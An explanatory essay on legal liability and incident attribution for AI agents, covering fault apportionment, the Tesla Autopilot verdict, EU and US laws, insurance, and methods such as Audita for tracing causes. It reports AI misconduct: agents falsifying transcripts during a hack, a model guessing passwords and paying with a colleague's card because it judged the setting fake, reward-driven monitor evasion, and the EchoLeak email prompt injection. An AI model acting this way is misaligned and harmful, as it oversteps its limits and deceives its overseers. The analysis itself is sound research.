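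Suppose the hospital saved $40,000 a year by dropping the second pharmacist's check, and the check would have removed a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss was $100,000 a year, more than the savings, so dropping the check was negligent. If the chance had been 1%, the expected loss would have been $10,000 a year and dropping the check would have been reasonable.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, doubts that courts can fill in this formula for AI. A hospital may buy a tool because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, and no amount of effort would then let a doctor verify its output. When an accident happens, judges may just assume that somebody neglected a precaution, and Htin worries that the nearest human will take the blame. After Uber's crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the test driver with negligent homicide, while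 the company settled with the victim's family. Htin would keep negligence but shift the burden of proof. If an AI system did harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm even if it took every precaution. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. The usual justification is that the manufacturer can prevent defects more cheaply than anyone else and can spread the remaining cost over all its customers. Strict liability differs less from negligence in practice than in theory, because many American courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer design.

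### What each rule pays on a loss of $100,000

When several people are at fault, American juries usually give each a percentage. What those percentages are worth depends on two sets of rules. One set deals with the victim's own fault:

- Under comparative fault, the victim's compensation falls by their own percentage.
- Under contributory negligence, a victim who is at fault at all gets nothing.
- Under a 50% bar, a victim who bears half the fault or more gets nothing, and anyone below that loses only their own percentage.

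The other set deals with the defendants:

- Under several liability, each defendant owes only their own percentage.
- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything they are owed from any one defendant.
- Under a 51% threshold, the victim can do this only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

In an invented case, the manager of a photo studio tells an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive, and it deletes a freelance photographer's archive, worth $100,000. The company that deployed the agent had let it erase files permanently without asking. The manager had not checked what was on the drive, and the photographer had no backup. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the company, 30% on the manager and 10% on the photographer.

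| Rule | Most the company can owe | Most the manager can owe | Photographer gets if both can pay | Photographer gets if the manager has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability above a 51% threshold | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
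| 50% bar, several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability changes who bears the loss when a liable party cannot pay, but it does not increase what the photographer is owed. A company that has paid the full $90,000 can normally try to recover $30,000 from the manager, but if he is broke, the company bears that loss, not the photographer. The rule can also be hard on the manager, who could owe the full $90,000 if the company went bankrupt, even though he was only 30% at fault.

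Under these thresholds, a one-point change in fault can greatly change what is owed. If the jury keeps the photographer at 10% and puts the company at 50% and the manager at 40%, the company owes $50,000 under the 51% threshold. If the jury moves one point from the manager to the company, the company can owe $90,000. Under the 50% bar, a photographer who is 49% at fault is owed $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault gets nothing. Nobody can measure fault to within one percentage point, so a large part of the money may depend on a more or less arbitrary number.

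If a separate company had trained the model, the jury might have had a fourth party to consider. Nguyen and colleagues leave a separate developer out of their scenarios because developers and deployers are usually both corporations and can agree by contract how to share such losses.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami has already divided fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

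In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Those sums are Tesla's 33% share, so the whole loss was about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

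The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish and pointed out that the jury had held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict in July, lists the appeal as pending.

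The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and the driver the larger share, but it awarded punitive damages against Tesla. These findings can be consistent because a percentage compares the parties with one another, while punitive damages depend on how badly one of them behaved. Someone with a third of the fault may have behaved worse than someone with two thirds. The appeal court has to decide whether Tesla behaved badly enough to justify punitive damages, and the 33% does not settle that question.

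### At-risk behaviour in law

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find something close to what hospitals call reckless behaviour. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the instruction on gross negligence, which required conduct so careless that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's safety. "Conscious disregard" matches the hospital definition, but "indifference" is wider, since a company can be indifferent to a danger it never examined.

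At-risk behaviour normally counts as ordinary negligence. Eng and Schweikart note that negligence covers both unintentional errors and risky choices, but not recklessness. So a court may treat a nurse who misread a label the same as one who habitually skipped the scan, although a hospital would not.

| Hospital category | Usual legal category | Hospital's response | Possible legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
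| Human error | Negligence, if a reasonable person would have avoided the error | Support | Compensation |
| At-risk behaviour | Negligence; gross or criminal negligence in extreme cases | Coaching | Compensation, occasionally punishment |
| Reckless behaviour | Gross negligence or recklessness | Sanction | Compensation, punitive damages or prosecution |

The line between at-risk and reckless behaviour is blurred. Eng and Schweikart describe a "twilight zone" in criminal law, where "wilful", "wanton", "reckless" and "gross" negligence overlap. Prosecutors charged RaDonda Vaught, for example, with reckless homicide, but the jury convicted her of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide, which does not require the accused to have been aware of the risk.

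The law is also stricter about common shortcuts. In March 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warning. Few other tugs carried radios, so the owners would have passed a substitution test. In 1932 Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Judges have usually deferred more to custom in cases against doctors, but an AI developer could not safely rely on the defense that its competitors release models with the same hazard.

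A hospital can coach the pharmacist because her conduct was at-risk, and compensate the patient because the same conduct was negligent. The two decisions don't conflict as long as the hospital or its insurer pays the compensation.

### The European Union's no-fault rules

The most ambitious no-fault rules for AI are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law. The new rules cover software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. They apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but an older product counts as new if it is substantially modified, even by a software update.

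If the overdose happened in Europe with a new product, these rules would help the patient in several ways:

- The company that developed the agent counts as its manufacturer. The hospital would count as one too if it had built the agent for its own use, and possibly if it had substantially modified it.
- A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its hazards, so the warning deep in the documentation would not be enough to protect the developer.
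- Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. A pharmacist who approves requests unread is easy to foresee.
- The developer's liability to the patient does not shrink because the pharmacist or the hospital also made mistakes. A court may reduce it only for the patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for.
- If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, she can claim all of it from either one.

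A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so the patient does not have to show that anyone wrote or wanted the harmful behaviour. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Developers have one defence that may matter a great deal for learned behaviour. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, regardless of what the company itself knew.

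The rules also have large gaps. Only people can claim, not organisations, so the companies whose systems Claude models entered during tests would get nothing. Claimants can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data, but not for property used only for work or data used even partly for work. The rules therefore wouldn't cover the photographer's archive, or money that an agent loses or wrongly spends. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Victims in these cases have to rely on contracts or ordinary national liability law.

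National parliaments also have to act, because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive, and another twelve of the 27 countries had drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. The countries will also differ on the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, which Germany mostly keeps and Finland excludes.

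The European Commission proposed a second directive, specifically on AI liability, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies should prevent harm, so victims still need a separate route to compensation.

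### California and Colorado

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this as AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

The section does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, argue the comparative fault of others. In the overdose case, the developer could not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could argue that the hospital removed the second check. The patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cites the state's general rule that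 people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injuries on themselves.

Colorado has gone further and told courts how to split fault between developers and deployers, though only in a narrow class of cases. Its governor signed Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. According to the legislature's summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law allocates fault in unlawful discrimination suits that people can already bring and creates no new right to sue.

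In those suits, courts allocate fault according to each party's relative responsibility. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. Another firm, Finnegan, notes that a developer can be liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. A hospital whose software wrongly ranked patients by race might share fault with the developer under this clause, but the overdose would not qualify because it was not discrimination.

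The Colorado law's duties for developers and deployers take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay them.

### Delay, silence and the ability to pay

Litigation is slow. Benavides died in April 2019, the jury reached its verdict more than six years later, and Tesla's appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash. AI developers replace their models within months, so a verdict that took as long would concern a product that nobody had used for years. Supporters can reply that most claims settle before trial, as McGee's did, and that companies may take more care as soon as they expect to pay. Strict liability should also shorten some cases by removing the dispute over reasonable care, though the parties can argue for just as long about whether a product was defective.

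A second complaint is that companies can benefit in lawsuits from withholding information. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla repeatedly denied having key data from the crash until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla called this an honest mistake. Either way, a family that could not afford such an expert might have lost.

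Under the European rules, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut either presumption. These rules discourage defendants from withholding evidence after someone has sued, but they do little for a victim who doesn't know that an AI agent was involved, as Services Australia didn't for 12 weeks. To help such victims, lawmakers need to impose reporting duties, which can coexist with the confidentiality that protects staff who report.

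The complaint that outcomes depend on who can pay is harder to answer. Under several liability, a victim loses whatever an insolvent defendant owes. Joint and several liability solves this by making defendants who have money cover the loss, even if they were only slightly at fault. Jurors in the Tesla case were also told to consider the company's resources when they set the punitive award. The $200 million award was 0.02% of Tesla's value, which Hanson Bridgett estimated at about $1 trillion. A penalty has to take some account of wealth to deter a company of that size, but a smaller manufacturer would have paid less for the same conduct.

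As a compromise, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that states that have moved to several liability could restore joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They propose this because mock jurors who are not allowed to blame the AI often shift its share to the victim or the user. The victim's compensation would still be reduced by their own percentage of fault, but a careless deployer with money would have to cover the share of a co-defendant who couldn't pay.

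Htin thinks that strict liability acts as a tax on innovation when developers have to pay for remote risks they could not foresee, and that it could stifle open-source software. The European Union's rules partly address this objection. They exempt open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and they let small software firms agree with larger manufacturers that the larger firm will not recover compensation from them. But the rules bar national governments from capping a manufacturer's total liability, so a widespread defect could cost a company far more than it has.

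### Insurance

Insurance turns a large, unlikely loss into a small, regular cost. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim over an AI agent. Together they can expect ten claims a year, or $10 million, so each can cover its risk for $10,000 plus the insurer's costs. The injured patient gets paid even if the hospital at fault could not have afforded it. Insurers can also charge less to hospitals that keep a second check, which gives the others a reason to restore it. They also see patterns across claims that a single hospital would miss.

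This works only if the claims are mostly independent of one another. If 300 of those hospitals use the same model and one defect leads to a claim at each, the insurer owes $300 million but has collected premiums to cover only $10 million. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious danger because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

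Trout and colleagues also find the insurance market unprepared. Most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from general policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from those policies, which leaves customers without cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Past claims are a poor guide to prices when the technology changes this fast, so the researchers want insurers to test agents directly, much as insurers already test clients' defences against hackers.

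Trout and the co-authors think that, with that kind of work, the insurance industry could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030. Trout works for an AI insurance company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have an interest in the market they describe. Even they do not expect ordinary policies to cover the worst cases, such as an attack that brings down critical infrastructure. Those cases would need a fund shared by the developers, bonds that pass the risk to investors, or a government guarantee.

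An insurer that has paid a victim usually wants to recover the money from whoever else was at fault, and to do that it must know what happened. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Strict liability does not remove this need, because a claimant who no longer has to prove carelessness must still show that the defect caused the harm.

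## Whether incident records show who caused the harm

Courts and insurers need proof of what caused a harm, and so does anyone who wants to judge a model's conduct, learn from an incident or grade the people involved. For an AI agent, most of the evidence is in records: logs of what it read and did, its settings, and the minutes and approvals of the organisations behind it. Complete records can show what an agent did. It is harder to work out which of its many actions caused the harm, and existing methods do not convert the answer into shares of blame.

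### Records for each kind of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, build on methods that investigators in fields such as aviation use to trace an accident back from one person's error to the organisation. They sort the causes of incidents into three types. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs. Contextual factors belong to a particular task or setting. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term covers only visible behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

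Cognitive errors are the closest of the three to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, much as Reason's active failures arise from latent conditions. The framework fits the gentamicin overdose, in which an agent took a weight in pounds for kilograms:

| Type of cause | What it covers | In the overdose | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools | The model tends to guess missing units | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting software, system documents, change logs |
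| Contextual factor | The task, the tools, the information available | The clerk left out the unit | User requests, outside information the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive error | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | The agent treated 154 pounds as 154 kilograms | Reasoning text, actions, timestamps |

Investigators have no separate record of a cognitive error, so they infer it from the agent's actions and its reasoning text, which may not reflect what drove the action. The same evidence is also relevant to the other two types. In the overdose, investigators would see in the log that the agent received "154" and calculated a dose for 154 kilograms. To learn whether the model usually guesses units, they would need the developer's test results or would have to rerun the same version with the same settings. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers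 to keep version details and change logs, and to give investigators secure access to the model after severe incidents.

The agent's logs would not cover the hospital committee's decision to drop the second check. Sidhu and colleagues list the organisational records that would cover it: design changes after release, documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and approvals. These records matter more for grading the human parties than anything the agent wrote.

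Even a small gap in the records can prevent investigators from working out who caused the harm. For example, if an agent works in a web browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Records can also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach nearly eight weeks after it happened, so under a 30-day limit those logs would have been gone by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account, even before anyone reports an incident.

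### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it in 2025.

Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues found a likely cause of each type but could not determine any of them precisely. The software around the model failed to filter out the malicious email or block the leak, but its design is not public. The attacker's instructions reached the inbox, but few details are public about which wordings work. The model either mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or detected that they were malicious and followed them anyway.

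To judge the model, an investigator would need to know which of those two things it did, and to judge Microsoft, whether its engineers had foreseen this kind of attack and how they had tested the filter.

To settle these questions, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the documents and change logs for Copilot's defences. The change logs would also help them assess whether Microsoft's fix removed the cause or only stopped one version of the attack.

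### Finding the agent and the step

Even with a full log, someone has to find the action that caused the harm, which is especially hard when several AI agents divide a task and pass results back and forth. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the action that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

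The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carries through to the final answer. The misreading is the responsible step, although the wrong answer appears later.

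Zhang and colleagues got their best average scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It named the agent at fault 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and found the faulty step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Newer methods do much better. Guo and colleagues check how each agent used the information it received, and look for the point where a correct input became a wrong output. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed the log to a language model and train a second, smaller model to spot the responsible step from the first model's internal activity. The table separates software-assembled teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, from a hand-built team with much longer logs. The figures for Zhang and Guo come from tests in which the model did not see the correct answer to the task.

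| Accuracy on Who&When | Agent, software-built teams | Step, software-built teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | not given | 45.4% | not given | 33.3% |

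On the hand-built team, the best of these methods still picks the wrong step in two failures out of three. Scores are far higher when researchers plant the errors. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on a benchmark of this kind after training on part of it. But real incidents are more like the unplanned failures in Who&When.

Part of the difficulty is that the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases nobody could reliably identify the culprit from outputs alone. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records and then hid parts of them. With outputs only, their method named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 66%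 and the right step in 30%. Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised the step score to 33%. Better records therefore help a good deal, but the method still missed the right step in most cases.

Investigators also need a definition of the culprit, which even a perfect log cannot provide. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the invention is the responsible step. Chen and colleagues choose the failed check, because until then the team could still have recovered. Under Chen's rule, the culprit in the overdose would be the pharmacist who approved the dose, the person Elish's "crumple zone" describes.

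There may be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. It argues that benchmarks that allow only one answer mark reasonable answers wrong, and so make language models look worse than they are.

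This is tolerable in a learning review, because a team that wants to repair its system can follow up several plausible causes and look for patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which member of the hand-built team failed most often, despite many mistakes on individual cases. A conduct review or a lawsuit concerns one case, so methods that are accurate only in aggregate are little help. Even a correct answer identifies only a component of the system. If an agent misreads results, the fault may lie with the developer who trained its model or with the deployer who gave it poor instructions.

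### How Audita tests a cause

All of these methods depend on the log being genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated for it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

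Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed a system for disputes in which the companies involved have reason to distrust one another's logs. It works in five steps:

1. Every agent and human supervisor signs each message with a private digital key. The message lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is meant to have. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that anyone can detect a later change.
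2. The organisation running the system defines the harm as a condition that is either true or false, such as "the pump delivered more than the ordered dose".
3. Audita discards any command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the harm. A command to a pump that was switched off drops out here.
4. Audita looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm. This set is the cause. Sometimes removing a command makes a difference only if the test holds certain other facts as they actually were. Those facts are the witness set.
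5. Audita reruns the incident without the commands in the cause. If the harm is just as likely, it does not report them.

An omission can also be a cause. If a supervising agent had a duty to stop the pump and did not, Audita tests what would have happened if the agent had sent the stop command.

Each cause then gets a grade:

grade = 1 / (size of the cause + size of the witness set)

An agent that took part in several causes receives the highest of their grades.

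Suppose two agents each command the pump to deliver ten times the ordered dose, and either command is enough to cause the overdose. Removing either command alone would not prevent the overdose, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would clear both agents. Only removing both prevents the harm, so the cause contains two commands. No other facts need to be held fixed, so the witness set is empty. Each agent scores 1/(2 + 0), or one half.

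Two variations on this invented case show what the formula does:

| Situation | What would have prevented the overdose | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two commands was enough | Removing both | 1/(2 + 0) = ½ each | 1 |
| The overdose needed both commands | Removing either one | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 each | 2 |
| One command was enough, and a silent backup agent would have sent the same command if the first agent had not | Removing the command while keeping the backup silent | 1/(1 + 1) = ½ for the first agent, 0 for the backup | ½ |

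The grades are not shares of blame and, as Du and Chen stress, need not sum to one. The two halves in the first row do so only by coincidence. In the third row, the agent that sent the only command also scores one half, and nobody holds the other half. A jury that divides fault by percentage has to reach 100%. It could turn the second row's grades of 1 and 1 into 50% each, but nothing in the calculation supports that step. The grade measures how much would have had to be different for one agent's conduct to decide the outcome, not how badly that agent behaved compared with anyone else.

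### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Audita therefore reports the elements of negligence separately: duty, breach, causation (the grade) and harm (the declared outcome and its severity). It finds someone culpable only if they breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for courts, regulators and insurers, who would still have to apportion liability.

Separate findings on breach and causation let an investigator record combinations that a single label hides. The nurse who skipped the scan but picked up the right vial breached a duty without causing harm, and the finding of breach would be enough to prompt coaching. An agent that accurately passes on a wrong instruction is a cause of the harm but has breached no duty.

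Separating cause from culpability also protects innocent agents from being framed. A rogue agent can frame another by sending a harmful command only if the other agent's routine message appears first. That message is then a cause, because the harm would not have happened without it. In all 600 of Du and Chen's simulated incidents, the attacker made a rule-abiding agent a cause of the harm. Audita identified the attacker every time and never found the rule-abiding agent culpable.

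Findings of culpability depend on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts of their incidents the same and changed only the standard of duty, the findings flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the overdose, the pharmacist complied with a duty to "approve each change" but breached a duty to "check each dose". The hospital would normally write that duty, and it has an interest in the outcome. A breach also does not show whether she knew of the danger, so Audita cannot distinguish human error from at-risk or reckless behaviour.

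### Audita's test results

Du and Chen first tried Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. They measured error by adding up the gaps between the reported grades and the correct ones. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589. Audita averaged 0.159, even without access to the correct answers. In 138 of 145 failures, naming one culprit would have left out a cause, because one agent had made the mistake and another, whose job was to combine the answers properly, could have prevented it.

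Du and Chen's second test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a robot-run facility, based on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all five types of accident, including those where either of two commands was enough to cause the harm and those where a halt command was missing. The language-model judges' average error was between 0.30 and 0.34. Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed no one, while the judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A chatbot given real incident logs may likewise blame someone when nobody was at fault.

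Du and Chen designed both the method and the benchmark, and they derived the correct grades from the same theory of causation that Audita uses. The perfect score therefore confirms only that the software calculates what they intended. No one has tested whether injured people, engineers or judges would accept those grades, or how Audita performs on physical robots or commercial systems.

The advantage also disappears when nobody can rerun the incident. On Who&When's fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while ordinary methods using the same language model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

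### When Audita's assumptions fail

Audita's guarantees depend on the assumptions that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Exact replay fails for most hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. A hospital cannot freeze the model's version, and the servers process many requests at once, which slightly alters the order of the arithmetic and can change the output. For these models, Audita can only rerun the incident many times, estimate how much a command raised the risk, and measure how closely the reruns match the original. That may still be useful evidence, as Anthropic's resampling of Mythos 5 was. But Anthropic was rerunning its own model, while a hospital or an injured patient would need the developer's cooperation.

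Even when replay is exact, computing time limits the analysis. It doubles with each additional command that might have caused the harm, and passes one second at about eight commands. At that rate, an incident with 30 such commands would take about seven weeks.

Stolen keys are a risk whether or not the model is hosted, and a thief's messages would count as the owner's conduct. A valid signature proves only which key signed a message, not that the message is true.

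The assumption that influence is recorded fails whenever agents coordinate through a shared file or a supervisor gives an instruction by telephone. Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the record. Audita then missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any to the wrong party. The developer's influence is also off the record, because training takes place before the first message. Audita can identify the agent that sent a harmful command, but not whose decision, if anyone's, gave the model the tendency to send it.

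## Whether a learned behaviour can be traced to a developer's decision

Hospital reviewers can usually trace a latent condition to a decision, such as buying lookalike vials or cutting the night staff. James Reason assumed that someone had made such a decision, whether or not it was a mistake. Ezell and colleagues carried this assumption over to AI when they defined system factors as "design and development choices" that contribute to incidents.

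A developer chooses the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises on and the results that earn a reward, but nobody chooses every tendency the model develops. A reviewer can therefore find many decisions in a model's history and still not know which of them, if any, produced the behaviour that caused the harm.

### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic looked for the source of the model's biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the tasks reward convenient excuses, excuses should become more common as training goes on. Anthropic used automated classifiers to count how often a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it.

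In Mythos 5's training, the share of such episodes fell from 3.4% at an early stage to 2.0% at a late one. The share also fell in one of the four other models examined, and stayed at roughly 2.5 to 3% in the other three. Anthropic concluded that its training exercises do not obviously reward the behaviour. It found no definitive root cause and does not fully understand why the behaviour was so severe in Mythos 5.

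Even if the rate is flat or falling, the habit could have come from an earlier stage of training, and reinforcement learning could have preserved it without strengthening it. The classifiers also mostly found mild cases. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check for a violation. In only 0.5% was its excuse that the surroundings were not real, which was the one that mattered in the incident. Anthropic cannot say how closely the mild cases are related to the severe one.

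*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to keep suspecting the rewards. Suppose an exercise awards 10 points for success and honest work succeeds 20% of the time, for an average of 2 points. Breaking a safety rule raises the success rate to 90%, for an average of 9 points. A monitor catches a quarter of the violations and deducts 20 points for each one it catches, which lowers the average by 5. Breaking the rule still earns an average of 4 points, twice as much as honest work, so training favours it. If the monitor caught 40% of violations, honest work would earn more, but Baum warns that further training can also make a model better at evading the monitor.

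Baum argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning in a similar way, even when nobody scores the reasoning. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) supports the first half of the argument with an experiment in which ordinary task rewards increased profitable rule-breaking, including on tasks where the model had shown none before. Neither work shows that this happened to Mythos 5.

Anthropic found one possible cause. In some training exercises, Mythos 5 operated mock websites with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. It sometimes responded by guessing passwords, inventing data or paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that none of it was real. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes. The websites were indeed fake, but Anthropic suspects that a model that practises mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Somebody decided to use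 mock websites, for the good reason that a model should not practise on real ones, but it would be strange to call that a decision to make Mythos 5 reckless.

### The exercises that Anthropic left out

Anthropic had more success finding what reduces biased reasoning. Some of its exercises teach a model to respect limits. One type makes an ordinary task impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

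A few early forms of these exercises were ready when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so it trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company usually saw between training runs. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

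In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a broader set of these exercises. They then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Trained further with the broader set of exercises | 2.8 |
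| As released | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it does not show where the fault came from. A doctor can likewise cure an infection with antibiotics without learning where the patient caught it. The evidence also does not show how the rejected version would have behaved, because that version had only a few early exercises.

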